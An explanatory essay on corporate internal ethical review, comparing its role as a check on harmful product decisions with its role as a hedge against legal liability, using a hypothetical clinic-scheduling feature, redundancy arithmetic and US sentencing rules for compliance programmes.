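# Ethics as insurance: internal ethical review as a check on corporate decisions and a hedge against liability

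## What internal ethical review is, and the two reasons companies give for it

Internal ethical review is a procedure in which people inside a company, or people it appoints, judge whether a planned product, deal or study is acceptable, not just legal. American arms makers adopted early versions in the 1980s, and the large technology companies now review thousands of products a year. Companies give two reasons for the expense. The first is that review is a check on bad decisions, because it gives someone other than the decision-maker the power to stop, delay or change them. The second is that review is a hedge. If a bad decision goes through anyway and causes harm, a company that can show it reviewed the matter should lose less, whether or not the review made harm less likely.

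The practice grew out of fraud cases. By May 1985, 45 of the US Defense Department's 100 largest contractors were under investigation in 131 cases, according to the Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management's *Conduct and Accountability* (1986), a report to President Reagan. That year the weapons maker General Dynamics opened what the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Timeline of Business Ethics and Compliance* lists as the first business ethics office. By June 1986 at least 32 contractors had pledged to write codes of conduct, train staff in them, protect employees who reported violations and have outside directors review compliance. The commission wanted these measures to improve conduct, but it also wrote that a code should "preserve or enhance a contractor's reputation for integrity", so protecting the company was a purpose from the start. In November 1991 federal guidelines for sentencing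 convicted organisations came into force. According to Grilli, Maass and Ray's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), the commissioners who issued them hoped they would give companies a "powerful financial reason" to run compliance programmes. Technology companies adopted the practice late, and *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) traces their hiring of ethics staff to a run of scandals over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum, racial bias in facial recognition, and tools built for battlefields and immigration enforcement.

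### One product, from questionnaire to launch

A hypothetical company sells scheduling software to clinics. The software predicts which patients will miss their appointments. When the predicted chance is high, it books a second patient into the same slot, so the clinic loses less money on missed appointments. Many of the patients who miss appointments have no car, or they work shifts they cannot swap. When both patients turn up, one has to wait, and over a year the same people will do most of the waiting.

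At Microsoft, review begins with a short questionnaire. Staff answer factual questions about a project, and software then assigns it requirements that match its risk, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. A project goes to a closer "Sensitive Uses" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's example of an effect on life opportunities is a system that prioritises access to healthcare, so the clinic feature would probably qualify. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company ran nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews.

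Next the manager writes an impact assessment, a document that lists the people a product will affect, how it could hurt them, and what the team will do about each harm. She notes that the feature will make some patients wait more than others, and she proposes a cap on how often the software may double-book the same person.

The assessment goes to the ethics office, which many technology firms call a responsible-AI office. This is a standing team of ethics owners, employees whose formal job is to run or promote a company's ethical review. Their titles vary, and Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) lists "responsible AI lead" and "civil liberties lead" among them. The office sends the clinic assessment back because nobody has tested the cap. The ethics owners want waiting times from a trial clinic, broken down by neighbourhood. They also ask why the company does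 not use the same prediction to send a reminder or arrange a lift.

The manager disagrees, and the case goes to the review board, a group of outsiders or of senior people from several departments that settles hard cases. Boards' powers vary widely. Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leaders (Schuett 2023, *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*). Google announced an outside council and shut it down a week later amid protest over some of the members.

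Pre-launch sign-off comes last, when a named person or group must approve the release. Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). In the invented company, the sales director wants to release the feature before the quarter ends. The feature waits for the trial results if the people who sign off can refuse, but ships on Friday if they only confirm that an assessment exists.

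A company can keep every one of these forms of review and still change who makes the decisions. Meta is a recent example. Its reviewers once had to approve a product or feature update before it could be released to billions of users. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) cites internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. The team then verifies for itself that it has met the requirements. A human reviews the project if it involves new risks or if the team asks. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audits the system's decisions. Zvika Krieger, its director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments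 of this kind had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta has since added AI that pre-fills review documents and flags risks early, with human experts still part of the process, according to Digital Watch's *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta*. Meta still uses a questionnaire and keeps a record, but most projects no longer need approval from anyone outside the product team.

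### How it differs from legal compliance and public relations

Three people at the clinic-software company could each have a different job to do on the same feature. A lawyer in compliance, the department that makes sure a company follows laws and its own rules, checks whether the clinics may use appointment records in this way and whether any rule forbids overbooking. Someone in the press office works out how to announce the feature and what to tell a journalist who has heard about the waiting times. The ethical reviewer has to decide whether the company should make people without cars wait longest, even if the law allows it and the press never notices. One of the people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed defined ethics as doing the right thing "when the wrong thing is possible or easy and legal".

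In practice, ethical review overlaps with legal compliance. According to current and former employees, Meta's privacy reviews were required as a result of a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which makes them legal compliance as much as ethics. Microsoft's central list of AI risks covers "legal and policy risks", and its Sensitive Uses team also gives early warning of products that new laws may class as high-risk. Moss and Metcalf found in *Ethics Owners* that some colleagues see ethics owners as one more compliance function, and an annoying one.

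Ethics work is harder to separate from public relations, because outside pressure created most of these jobs. Metcalf and colleagues still maintain that a public-relations officer smooths over or redirects criticism, whereas an ethics owner has to turn it into practices that other employees will follow. That is a fair account of the job description, but the daily work may not match it. One engineer told them that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

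### The check and the hedge

Spelled out as an argument, the case for review as a check runs roughly like this:

1. Some of the projects a company plans would do harm that the people planning them do not see, or see and discount.
2. A reviewer who does not answer for a project's success is more likely to notice the harm and give it its proper weight.
3. The reviewer can stop, delay or change the project.
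4. So a company that reviews its projects does less harm.

Companies make this claim in public, sometimes in strong terms. In its statement for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, under which AI developers describe how they manage risk, Microsoft writes that if it finds a risk in its most advanced models that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company also claims to have declined to build and deploy particular AI applications.

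The case for review as a hedge needs different premises:

1. Some projects will do harm however carefully a company chooses them.
2. When harm occurs, courts, regulators and customers treat a company more leniently if it can show that it took care beforehand.
3. A review leaves evidence of care, such as a dated assessment with names on it.
4. So a company that reviews its projects loses less when one of them goes wrong.

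Companies rarely advertise hedging against liability as a reason for ethical review, but the idea is old. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, observed that organisations tend to treat compliance and corporate ethics as risk management that serves "an important insurance function".

The check argument concerns how much harm happens, while the hedge argument concerns the company's losses and leaves out the people who get hurt. The hedge argument does not require the reviewer to be able to stop anything, and the check argument does not require a written record.

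Some made-up figures show why a company may not notice the difference. Suppose the clinic-software company puts the chance of serious harm from its feature at one in ten, and its own loss in that event at $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers, for an expected loss of $2 million. A reviewer who gets the booking rule changed might halve the chance of harm, which cuts the expected loss to $1 million. A good file might instead halve the company's loss if harm occurs, to $10 million, which also cuts the expected loss to $1 million. The finance director has no reason to prefer one to the other, but the patients are safer only in the first case, where their risk falls to one in twenty.

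Internal review can be a check on decisions without being a hedge against liability, and the reverse. For example, a reviewer might read every assessment at the company and record his objections but have no power to delay a launch. If he warns that a feature will make the same patients wait repeatedly, the company can still ship it. If a regulator investigates a year later, the company can produce his file to show that it considered the effect on patients before launch. The review then protects the company without having constrained its decision, at least if the regulator treats the file as proof of care and not as proof that the company knew.

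Suppose a senior engineer at the same company has no ethics title, but everyone respects her judgement, and a feature does not go out if she says it is not ready. Over lunch she looks at the double-booking rule and says it is unfair to people who take the bus, and the team drops it. She writes nothing down. Patients are better off than they were under the careful recorder, but if a feature she approved hurts someone, the company's lawyers will have nothing to show that anyone thought about it. Her review is a check on the company's decisions but not a hedge against liability, and the check is fragile because the company loses it when she changes jobs.

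The two cases leave very different evidence for anyone judging whether review works. An auditor can count the recorder's files, but the engineer's successes are products that were never made. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch, so outsiders see far more of the paperwork than of the decisions to stop a product.

### What ethics owners said about their own work

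Metcalf and colleagues asked how far the people who run these reviews see them as a hedge against liability. They interviewed 17 people from well-known companies, all with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or sizeable offices in California. Two interviewees were outspoken workers without supervisory duties, and the rest led teams or had some responsibility for ethics in their job. The researchers considered the interviews alongside company texts and their own ethnographic fieldwork, which included sitting in on meetings of ethics owners.

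Nearly all the interviewees named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. Several said that fast-growing companies start to discuss ethics only once they are large and confident of surviving, and that the discussion is then about avoiding losses. One of them said that "ethics ... never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money." Another said that as a company matures, responsibility moves up from the data science and engineering managers "who are doing it for the right reasons" to "boards, senior executives, and general counsels" (companies' chief lawyers). The interviewee added that those people are liable for the infractions in some countries.

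The line about saving money fits the check as well as the hedge, because a company that drops a harmful product also avoids a lawsuit. The remark about boards and general counsels is better evidence for the hedge, because it ties the interest in ethics to who would be liable. Even clearer evidence comes from a leader in management consulting, who saw the future of technology ethics in procedures that remove reputational and legal risk. Metcalf and colleagues describe these procedures as, among other things, a hedge against being seen as inattentive to those risks, and a company can get that protection without preventing any harm.

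Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these motives are. The interviewees were ethics owners and advocates, so what they said about directors and chief lawyers is second-hand, and the fieldwork dates from the years when the jobs were new. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 161 studies that the field has since become more formal, with dedicated roles and routine documentation replacing individual advocates. Besides talking about protection, many of the people interviewed in 2019 said that close review made for better products.

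Ethics owners tended to lack authority. A senior leader in a research division explained that product teams have to find a review process useful, because if it is only a roadblock, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". Another ethics owner, also in a research department, said the job included negotiating for the power to approve a project.

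## Review as a check on decisions, and what happens when responsibility is spread

To stop a bad decision, a reviewer needs information about it, authority over it, independence from the people who want it, and a reason to use her authority even when that will make her unpopular. A company can easily provide some of these without the others. The ethics owners who had to bargain for the power to approve a project had only some of them.

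Reviewers get most of their information from the people under review. At the clinic-software company, the ethics office learned that nobody had tested the cap on double-booking only because the manager said so in her assessment. If she had described the cap without mentioning that it was untested, the office would probably have passed it. Whether reviewers work for the company also matters. Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier compare ethics boards made up of employees with boards that are separate legal entities. Employees get information more easily because they know whom to ask, but senior managers can disband their board at any time. An outside board is more independent but takes longer to learn how the company works.

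Reviewers' independence depends on how they are paid and whom they report to, and the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes a failure of each in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the securities the banks wanted to sell. Some of the agencies' own analysts knew that they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities. This business brought in almost half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse, and an agency that marked the securities down would soon have lost the client. The reporting-line failure was at the US agency that both regulated and promoted offshore oil drilling. Corruption made things worse there, but Thompson thinks the promotional work would probably have overshadowed safety anyway. An ethics owner who reports to the head of sales, or whose bonus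 depends on launch dates, has a similar conflict of interest.

Even people with information and authority may not act. In April 2010 an oil rig operated by BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. According to Thompson, many individuals had both the knowledge and the authority to change the practices behind the errors, but the pressure to save time and money evidently counted for more. An ethical reviewer regularly faces a milder form of this pressure. If she blocks a feature, the sales director is angry with her immediately, whereas the harm from a feature she lets through may come a year later, and a dozen other people will have approved it too.

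Review stops a bad project only when all four conditions hold. Suppose, generously, that a company meets each condition in 80% of the cases where a project is bad, and that the failures are unrelated. All four then hold in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of those cases. The company would score well on every line of an audit and still let most of its bad projects through. Perfecting one condition, say by making the reviewers completely independent, would raise the figure only to 51%.

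### Advisory, escalating and binding authority

Reviewers have different levels of authority. An advisory reviewer gives an opinion, and the people who want the project decide what to do with it. An escalating reviewer cannot stop a project alone but can take it to someone who can. A binding reviewer can stop a project alone.

Nearly all the ethics boards that Schuett looked at in 2023 could only advise, but their members still have some leverage. They can publish their advice or resign in public, as members of some AI company boards have done. Employees can threaten to leave in support, and shareholders can press the company. Most of this works only if outsiders hear about it, so it does little for an employee who reviews products in confidence and wants to keep her job.

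The value of escalation depends on whether the project waits for an answer. If the clinic feature can't launch until the directors have answered, the ethics office can delay it, and a sales director who wants to launch before the quarter ends will concede a lot to avoid that. If the feature ships on Friday and the directors discuss it the following Thursday, the office loses that leverage. It also matters who hears the case, because a chief executive who has already promised investors a launch date is a poor judge of an objection to the launch. Schuett thinks an ethics board's advice would reduce risk more easily if the board had a direct line to the company's directors, ideally to a risk committee.

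Schuett considers it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding on the company. An outside board can sign a contract in which the company promises to obey its decisions, perhaps with penalties. Even then the board cannot force the company to comply, because the worst legal consequence of refusing is that the company owes money. The contract can also contain an override, for example one that lets the directors reverse a decision if they vote against it by the same majority as the ethics board had. In 2023 the only ethics board with binding power was Meta's Oversight Board, which could decide what content stays on Meta's platforms. Schuett expects many companies to oppose a stronger board because it would take power away from them.

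A company's formal rules can overstate or understate a reviewer's power. An adviser whose chief executive always listens has more power than an officer who must approve launches but has never refused one. The number of projects a company changed or dropped after an objection would be a better guide. A company that mainly wants a record to show a court may see little to gain from turning advice into a veto, which would also reduce its control over launches.

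### One reviewer or three

When a reviewer misses something, the natural response is to add another. The argument for this comes from engineering, where redundancy means having more than one way to do the same job. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor, who wrote about redundancy in government, on a car with two separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, and a fault in one does not affect the other, both fail one time in a hundred. A third such circuit cuts the chance of having no brakes to one in a thousand.

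Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of bad projects. Three such reviewers, if they miss projects for unrelated reasons, will all miss the same bad project in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of cases. If any of them can stop a project, the company lets through one bad project in 125 instead of one in five.

Unlike brake circuits, reviewers know about each other, so each of the three might read less carefully because two colleagues will also be reading. If each now misses 45% of problems, together they miss 0.45 cubed, or about 9%. That is more than ten times what the company planned for, though still better than the 20% one careful reviewer would miss. The company would be better off with one careful reviewer only if each of the three missed more than about 58%, because 0.585 cubed is 20%.

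A shared source of error does more damage. Suppose that in 15% of bad projects the product team leaves the crucial fact out of the file, and that every reviewer reads the same file. Adding reviewers then can't bring the miss rate below 15%. The lone reviewer's 20% might be that 15% plus 5% from her own slips. Two colleagues reading the same file would catch nearly all of her slips but none of the omissions, so adding them would lower the miss rate only to about 15%. One extra reviewer who phones the clinics and collects his own facts would help much more. If he also misses 20%, for reasons unrelated to hers, together they miss 4%.

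These figures hold only if one objection is enough to stop a project, and a company may prefer a vote. Schuett points out that a board that needs a very large majority to adopt a decision may drift toward inaction. When the decision is to stop a launch, inaction means that the product ships. The table is for the same invented reviewers, assuming that each also wrongly objects to 5% of good projects.

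| Who can stop a project | Bad projects let through if each reviewer misses 20% | Bad projects let through if each misses 45% | Good projects stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer working alone | 20% | 45% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 9.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three together | 10.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| All three together | 48.8% | 83.4% | 0.01% |

If three careful reviewers must all agree to stop a project, they let through more than twice as many bad projects as one of them would alone. If the reviewers are careless, a majority vote is barely better than a single careless reviewer. But letting any one reviewer stop a project blocks one good project in seven, so a company has a legitimate reason to dislike that rule.

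### How much people relax

People do hold back when others could act, although the 45% is an invented number. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, invited New York University students to discuss personal problems over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a small room, and all the other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing about it. Some students believed that nobody else could hear him, some that one other person could, and some that four others could.

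Of the 13 students who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of the 26 who thought there was one other listener and 31% of the 13 who thought there were four others. The average time to respond rose across the three groups, from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166.

The victim needs only one listener to help, so the chance that at least one does matters more to him than the chance that any particular one does. Darley and Latané give it as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where n is the number of listeners and P is the chance that any one of them acts. With their figures for the end of the seizure, the victim's chance of help is about 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five, so the extra listeners add nothing. Early on they reduce his chance of help, which after 45 seconds was about even with a single listener and zero with a group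 of five. Within six minutes, 62% of the students in the largest group had reported the seizure, which is enough to make help from at least one of five almost certain. If a review board takes longer to object when it has more members, the product may have shipped by the time it does.

Darley and Latané suggest three reasons why people in a group hold back. Everyone shares the duty to help, so no one feels it strongly; the group will also share any blame; and someone else may already be helping. A reviewer can have the same thoughts about a questionable feature, especially if a lawyer and a security engineer are copied in on the same email. Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. The researchers thought they were still trying to decide. Personality tests, including one of social responsibility, did not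 predict who helped. If reviewers are like these students, hiring more conscientious people will not solve the problem.

There are good reasons to doubt that corporate reviewers are so like the students in the experiment. The students were strangers in small groups, and walls prevented the conversation that Darley and Latané thought might have counteracted the effect. Reviewers can talk, have weeks to decide and are paid to notice problems. The experiment is good evidence that people relax when they share a duty, and that this can cancel the benefit of having more people, but a company can't use it to predict how much its own reviewers will relax.

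### When an extra safeguard does harm

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to post more guards at its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Guards might shirk because they expected others to do the work, and each new recruit added to the risk that one was working for the terrorists. People might also take bigger risks because they felt protected.

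Sagan used aircraft engines to show how one bad unit can ruin the rest, in an example that Farnam Street reprints. An extra engine keeps the plane up if the others stop, but it is also one more engine that can explode. He assumed that 40% of engine failures knock out every other engine, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine also had a one in ten chance of failing on each flight, an invented and unrealistically high rate, a plane with one engine would crash on 10% of flights, a plane with two on 8.2% and a plane with three on 11.5%. Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it decided to put two engines on its 777.

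Adding a reviewer can do the same damage if one approval is enough to launch. If the clinic-software company has three offices that can each approve a feature, a product team refused by one can try another. When each office misses 20% of bad projects, a team that keeps asking will get a bad project approved 48.8% of the time. This matches the last row of the table because all three offices have to refuse a project to stop it. With only one office, the figure would be 20%, so the company would be safer if it closed the other two.

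Shirking is a weaker argument against adding people, because its effect depends on how much each person slackens as the group grows. Matthew Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) showed this with Sagan's own model, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. That force does best with two guards, at 84%, and is useless with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each extra guard cut everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then improves up to five guards, when it is about 92% effective, and declines only slowly after that. If each extra guard cuts the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the force gets close to 100% and stays there as many more guards are added. Bunn noted that there were no public data on how strong these effects are, and nobody seems to have measured them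 for ethical reviewers either.

Adding people can also make each person more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants had said that they would probably run from a serious attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. Bunn expected that a larger force would be more likely to stand and fight. Similarly, an ethics owner who would give in to a sales director when alone might hold out if a colleague agreed with her. Bunn also proposed measuring the effect of numbers in the exercises that plants already run, in which mock attackers with harmless weapons try to break in. A company could send a few deliberately harmful proposals through its review each year and count how many the reviewers stop. It could then replace the invented percentages with measured ones.

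Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation of a security force. As the force grew, security first improved and then fell, because more infiltrators got in and managers could not monitor so many guards. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltrators' effect worse. Guards and managers feeling safer did not by itself reduce security, but it brought the system closer to the point where an infiltrator could do serious damage. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, but the result agrees with the arithmetic for reviewers, where the incomplete file was a bigger problem than reviewers relaxing.

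The temptation to take bigger risks may matter more for the people under review than for the reviewers. Sagan thought it explained the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets first wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second rubber seal behind the first, but the cold had affected both. Other accounts emphasize pressure to launch or the engineers' habits of accepting risk, so the case is not conclusive. A product team could similarly write a hasty assessment because it expects the ethics office to catch any mistakes. Schuett warns that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board, and that this would be worst where the board can only do a quick check. The suggested remedy is to tell the teams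 plainly what the board will not do for them, and to give them incentives to do it themselves.

### Sharing tasks, sharing authority, sharing blame

When people say responsibility is shared, they may mean that the work, the power to decide, or the blame is shared. Each affects a review differently.

Sharing tasks is mostly useful. If one reviewer tests the cap on double-booking, another visits clinics, and a lawyer checks the rules on appointment records, none of them can assume that somebody else is doing their part. But they may all do their parts well while nobody asks whether the same few patients will still do most of the waiting. Sharing authority strengthens a review if each person can stop a project alone, and weakens it if they can only stop it together or if a product team can choose whom to ask.

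Sharing blame weakens the reason to act, and in a large organisation the problem is not only psychological. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. In later work on government failures, he argued that a leader who announces that he takes full responsibility typically suffers few consequences, and that the announcement ends the search for whoever made the mistake. He also argued that if only the organisation is responsible, everyone in it is equally guilty or everyone is excused, whatever they did.

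Thompson instead asks whether each person's actions or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether she acted under compulsion or in ignorance. This works better when the question is narrow. Perhaps nobody caused the whole of an enormous oil spill, but somebody skipped the usual precautions while drilling the well. Thompson also limits ignorance as an excuse. An executive need not have foreseen an employee's specific mistake to be responsible for it, as long as mistakes of that type are common enough that any competent official would guard against them. On this view, a director cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know the clinic assessment was incomplete if product teams often leave out awkward facts and he did nothing about it.

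Even when many people share responsibility, blame sometimes falls on the person nearest the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, though here a person takes the blame and protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it. One of its examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor, but the control room had no gauge that showed this directly. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about clogged pipes and chosen not to shut the reactor down, and they had told workers to cut corners when testing the valves.

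The same thing happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, with negligent homicide, although the software had also failed to recognise the woman. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, cites the case as an example of companies pushing responsibility onto operators and users. People can be blamed even when they have little control. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) mentions research in which people held even the occupants of fully automated cars responsible for crashes, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the harm.

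An ethics owner, like the safety driver, can be blamed for harm she had little power to prevent. Suppose she signed off on the clinic feature but saw only what the product team sent her and had no power to refuse. If patients come to harm, the form will still show her approval. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper about technology for emergencies, describes an operator who takes the blame for approving a medical priority that he had no means of checking. It recommends logs that record what the operator could see at the moment of approval as well as what he approved. A company could cheaply keep similar records in its own reviews. They would protect the reviewer from unfair blame, but they would reflect badly on the company whenever it had withheld information from her.

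People who sign off on a decision without any real choice may also not feel responsible for it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched over a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, of which a computer left six, four, two or one available and greyed out any others as unsafe. Participants could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last situation the drone crashed whatever they did. Those who had been left with a single action felt less responsible than the others, less able to affect the crash and less well informed about it. Having two, four or six actions made no detectable difference.

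This was a simulation with no real consequences, and it measured how people felt, not how carefully they worked. The participants also had little reason to reject everything, because that could not save the drone, whereas a reviewer who refuses to sign may well prevent a harm. Still, someone who can click one button or none is in a similar position to a reviewer who must sign a finished assessment on launch day. The result suggests that she needs at least two options that could work, such as approving the feature now or sending it back for a trial, but does not need many.

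### Naming one person

The obvious remedy is to make one person answer for each decision, so that she cannot tell herself that a colleague will deal with it or that the blame will be shared. British banking rules assign particular duties to named senior managers for this reason. Thompson recommends that governments similarly appoint specific overseers to watch for and correct defects in how an organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. He contrasts this with the commission on the 11 September attacks, which chose not to assign individual blame. It reported that "information was not shared", so anyone who wanted to fix the problem would have had trouble finding out whose job to change.

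Making one person answerable need not mean going back to a single reviewer. Suppose one of the three reviewers who had each relaxed and missed 45% is made answerable for the result. If she goes back to missing 20% while the other two stay as careless as before, the three together miss about 4%, down from 9%. That is also far better than the 20% she would miss alone, provided that any of them can still stop the project. The figures are invented, but it is sensible to let several people review and object while making one of them answerable for whether the review gets done.

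Naming someone does not by itself meet the other conditions, though. If the named person has no authority, the company has chosen in advance who will take the blame. Thompson wants organisations to give the people they name the information and independence that the job requires, and he uses credit-rating agencies as an example. The US Senate adopted a proposal under which banks would still have paid for ratings, but an independent board would have chosen the agency. Congress dropped it from the final law. Similarly, a company's directors could assign a reviewer to each project, so that the sales director would pay for the review out of his budget but have no say in who does it.

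Thompson also admits that overseers need oversight, and that adding levels of supervision recreates the problem of many hands. His solution is to give each body a different job. The ratings board, for instance, would have judged the agencies' standards, not individual ratings. In a company, the directors could check whether reviewers ever refuse anything and how often their objections are upheld, without re-reviewing the projects.

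A harder problem is that a named person can protect her reputation, and perhaps her career, without stopping a harmful project. She can write a careful memo recording her doubts, send it to enough people and let the launch go ahead, which is much easier than fighting the sales director. Whether naming her makes patients safer therefore depends on whether the company later judges her on what she did about the feature, which gives her a reason to stop it, or only on whether she put her concerns in writing.

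## What the law gives a company for having a review process

Courts and prosecutors, like a company judging its own reviewers, can give credit for any review process that has codes, files and named officers, or only for one that works. American and British law does some of both, and the benefits range from a smaller fine to a complete defence. Lawmakers offer these benefits because, without them, a company that looks for its own offences may only collect evidence against itself.

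Nearly all of these rewards concern breaches of the law. If the clinic software makes patients without cars wait longest, that may be unfair but legal, in which case no court will ask how the company reviewed it. But suppose the software also bills the insurer for both visits when two patients share a slot and one gives up and goes home, and the product team has kept quiet because the extra income helps to sell the software. That is fraud, and an ethics office that studied waiting times at a trial clinic might well have found it. Ethical review can therefore earn a company legal credit by uncovering a crime while investigating something else.

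### How a programme lowers a fine

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a federal judge calculates the range for a company's fine in two steps. The judge first sets a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain from the crime, any loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the crime. The judge then gives the company a culpability score, which is a total of points for how blameworthy it was. Each score has a lowest and a highest multiplier, and multiplying the base fine by each gives the two ends of the range. Judges must consider the range but need not keep to it.

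Suppose the base fine for the billing fraud is $20 million. Every company starts with 5 points, where the multipliers are 1 and 2, so the range is $20 million to $40 million. An effective compliance and ethics programme subtracts 3 points. At 2 points the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.8, so the range is $8 million to $16 million.

Other facts about the company also move the score, some of them further than a programme does.

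| The company's conduct | Culpability score | Fine range on a $20 million base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effective programme, no cooperation | 5 | $20–40 million |
| No effective programme, but full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 5 − 2 = 3 | $12–24 million |
| Effective programme, no cooperation | 5 − 3 = 2 | $8–16 million |
| Effective programme, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 | $1–4 million |
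| No effective programme, but the company reported the crime promptly, before any threat of exposure, then cooperated and accepted responsibility | 5 − 5 = 0 | $1–4 million |
| At least 5,000 employees, a top executive took part, no credits | 5 + 5 = 10 | $40–80 million |

A company that confesses early reduces its fine range to $1–4 million even without a programme. Having a programme as well lowers its score to −3 but leaves the range unchanged, because the multipliers stop falling at a score of zero. The judge may treat the negative score as a reason to choose a fine lower in the range. For a company willing to confess, a programme is useful mainly because it may find the crime while there is still time to report it.

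The credit reduces only the punishment. The court must order the company to repay its victims whenever practicable, and it adds to the fine any gain from the crime that the company has not already given up. In the billing case, the insurers would get their money back whether or not the company had an ethics office.

Base fines are also rising with inflation. In April 2026 the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) issued amendments that raise the base fine for a crime at level 30 on its scale of seriousness from $20 million to $25 million if the company commits it on or after 1 November 2026. With the same multipliers, the three-point credit then cuts the bottom of the range for such a crime by $15 million instead of $12 million.

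### What counts as effective, and who loses the credit

To earn the three points, a company must use due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and must promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct. The manual's minimum requirements include written standards, training, audits, discipline, a channel through which staff can report crimes without fear of retaliation, and a periodic assessment of which crimes are likely in the company's business. Directors must know how the programme works, and a senior executive must have overall responsibility for it. Whoever runs it day to day must have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board. An ethics owner who has to bargain for the power to approve a project would probably not have enough authority.

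A company's programme must be "generally effective" at preventing and detecting crime. Missing one crime does not necessarily disprove that, since judges see only companies whose programmes have just failed. Repeated similar misconduct does create doubt, as does falling short of usual industry practice, so a company's credit depends partly on what its competitors do.

Even a good programme earns no credit if the company unreasonably delays telling the authorities once it is aware of the crime. It also normally earns none if a top executive, the head of a unit of 200 or more employees, or someone responsible for the programme took part in the crime, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. Under the manual's definitions, a person condones a crime by knowing of it and not taking reasonable steps to stop it, and is wilfully ignorant if he does not investigate when the circumstances would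 lead a reasonable person to do so. If a reviewer who runs the programme knows about the double billing but only records her doubts in a memo and lets the launch go ahead, she may have condoned the fraud, and the company could lose the credit.

When the guilty person is a manager with substantial authority but below the top, the court presumes that the programme was ineffective, though the company may prove otherwise. A company can avoid both the bar and the presumption if it meets four conditions. The people who run the programme must report directly to the board or one of its committees, and none of them can have been involved in the crime. The programme must have detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company must have reported it promptly.

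Very few companies have received sentencing credit for having a compliance and ethics programme. Grilli and colleagues counted 11 among the 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, or about one in 450. The rate is about three in a thousand if environmental cases are excluded, which made up 24% of the total and to which the culpability score does not apply. Of all the organisations sentenced, 89.6% had no compliance and ethics programme. About 2% of the roughly 500 that may have had one received the credit.

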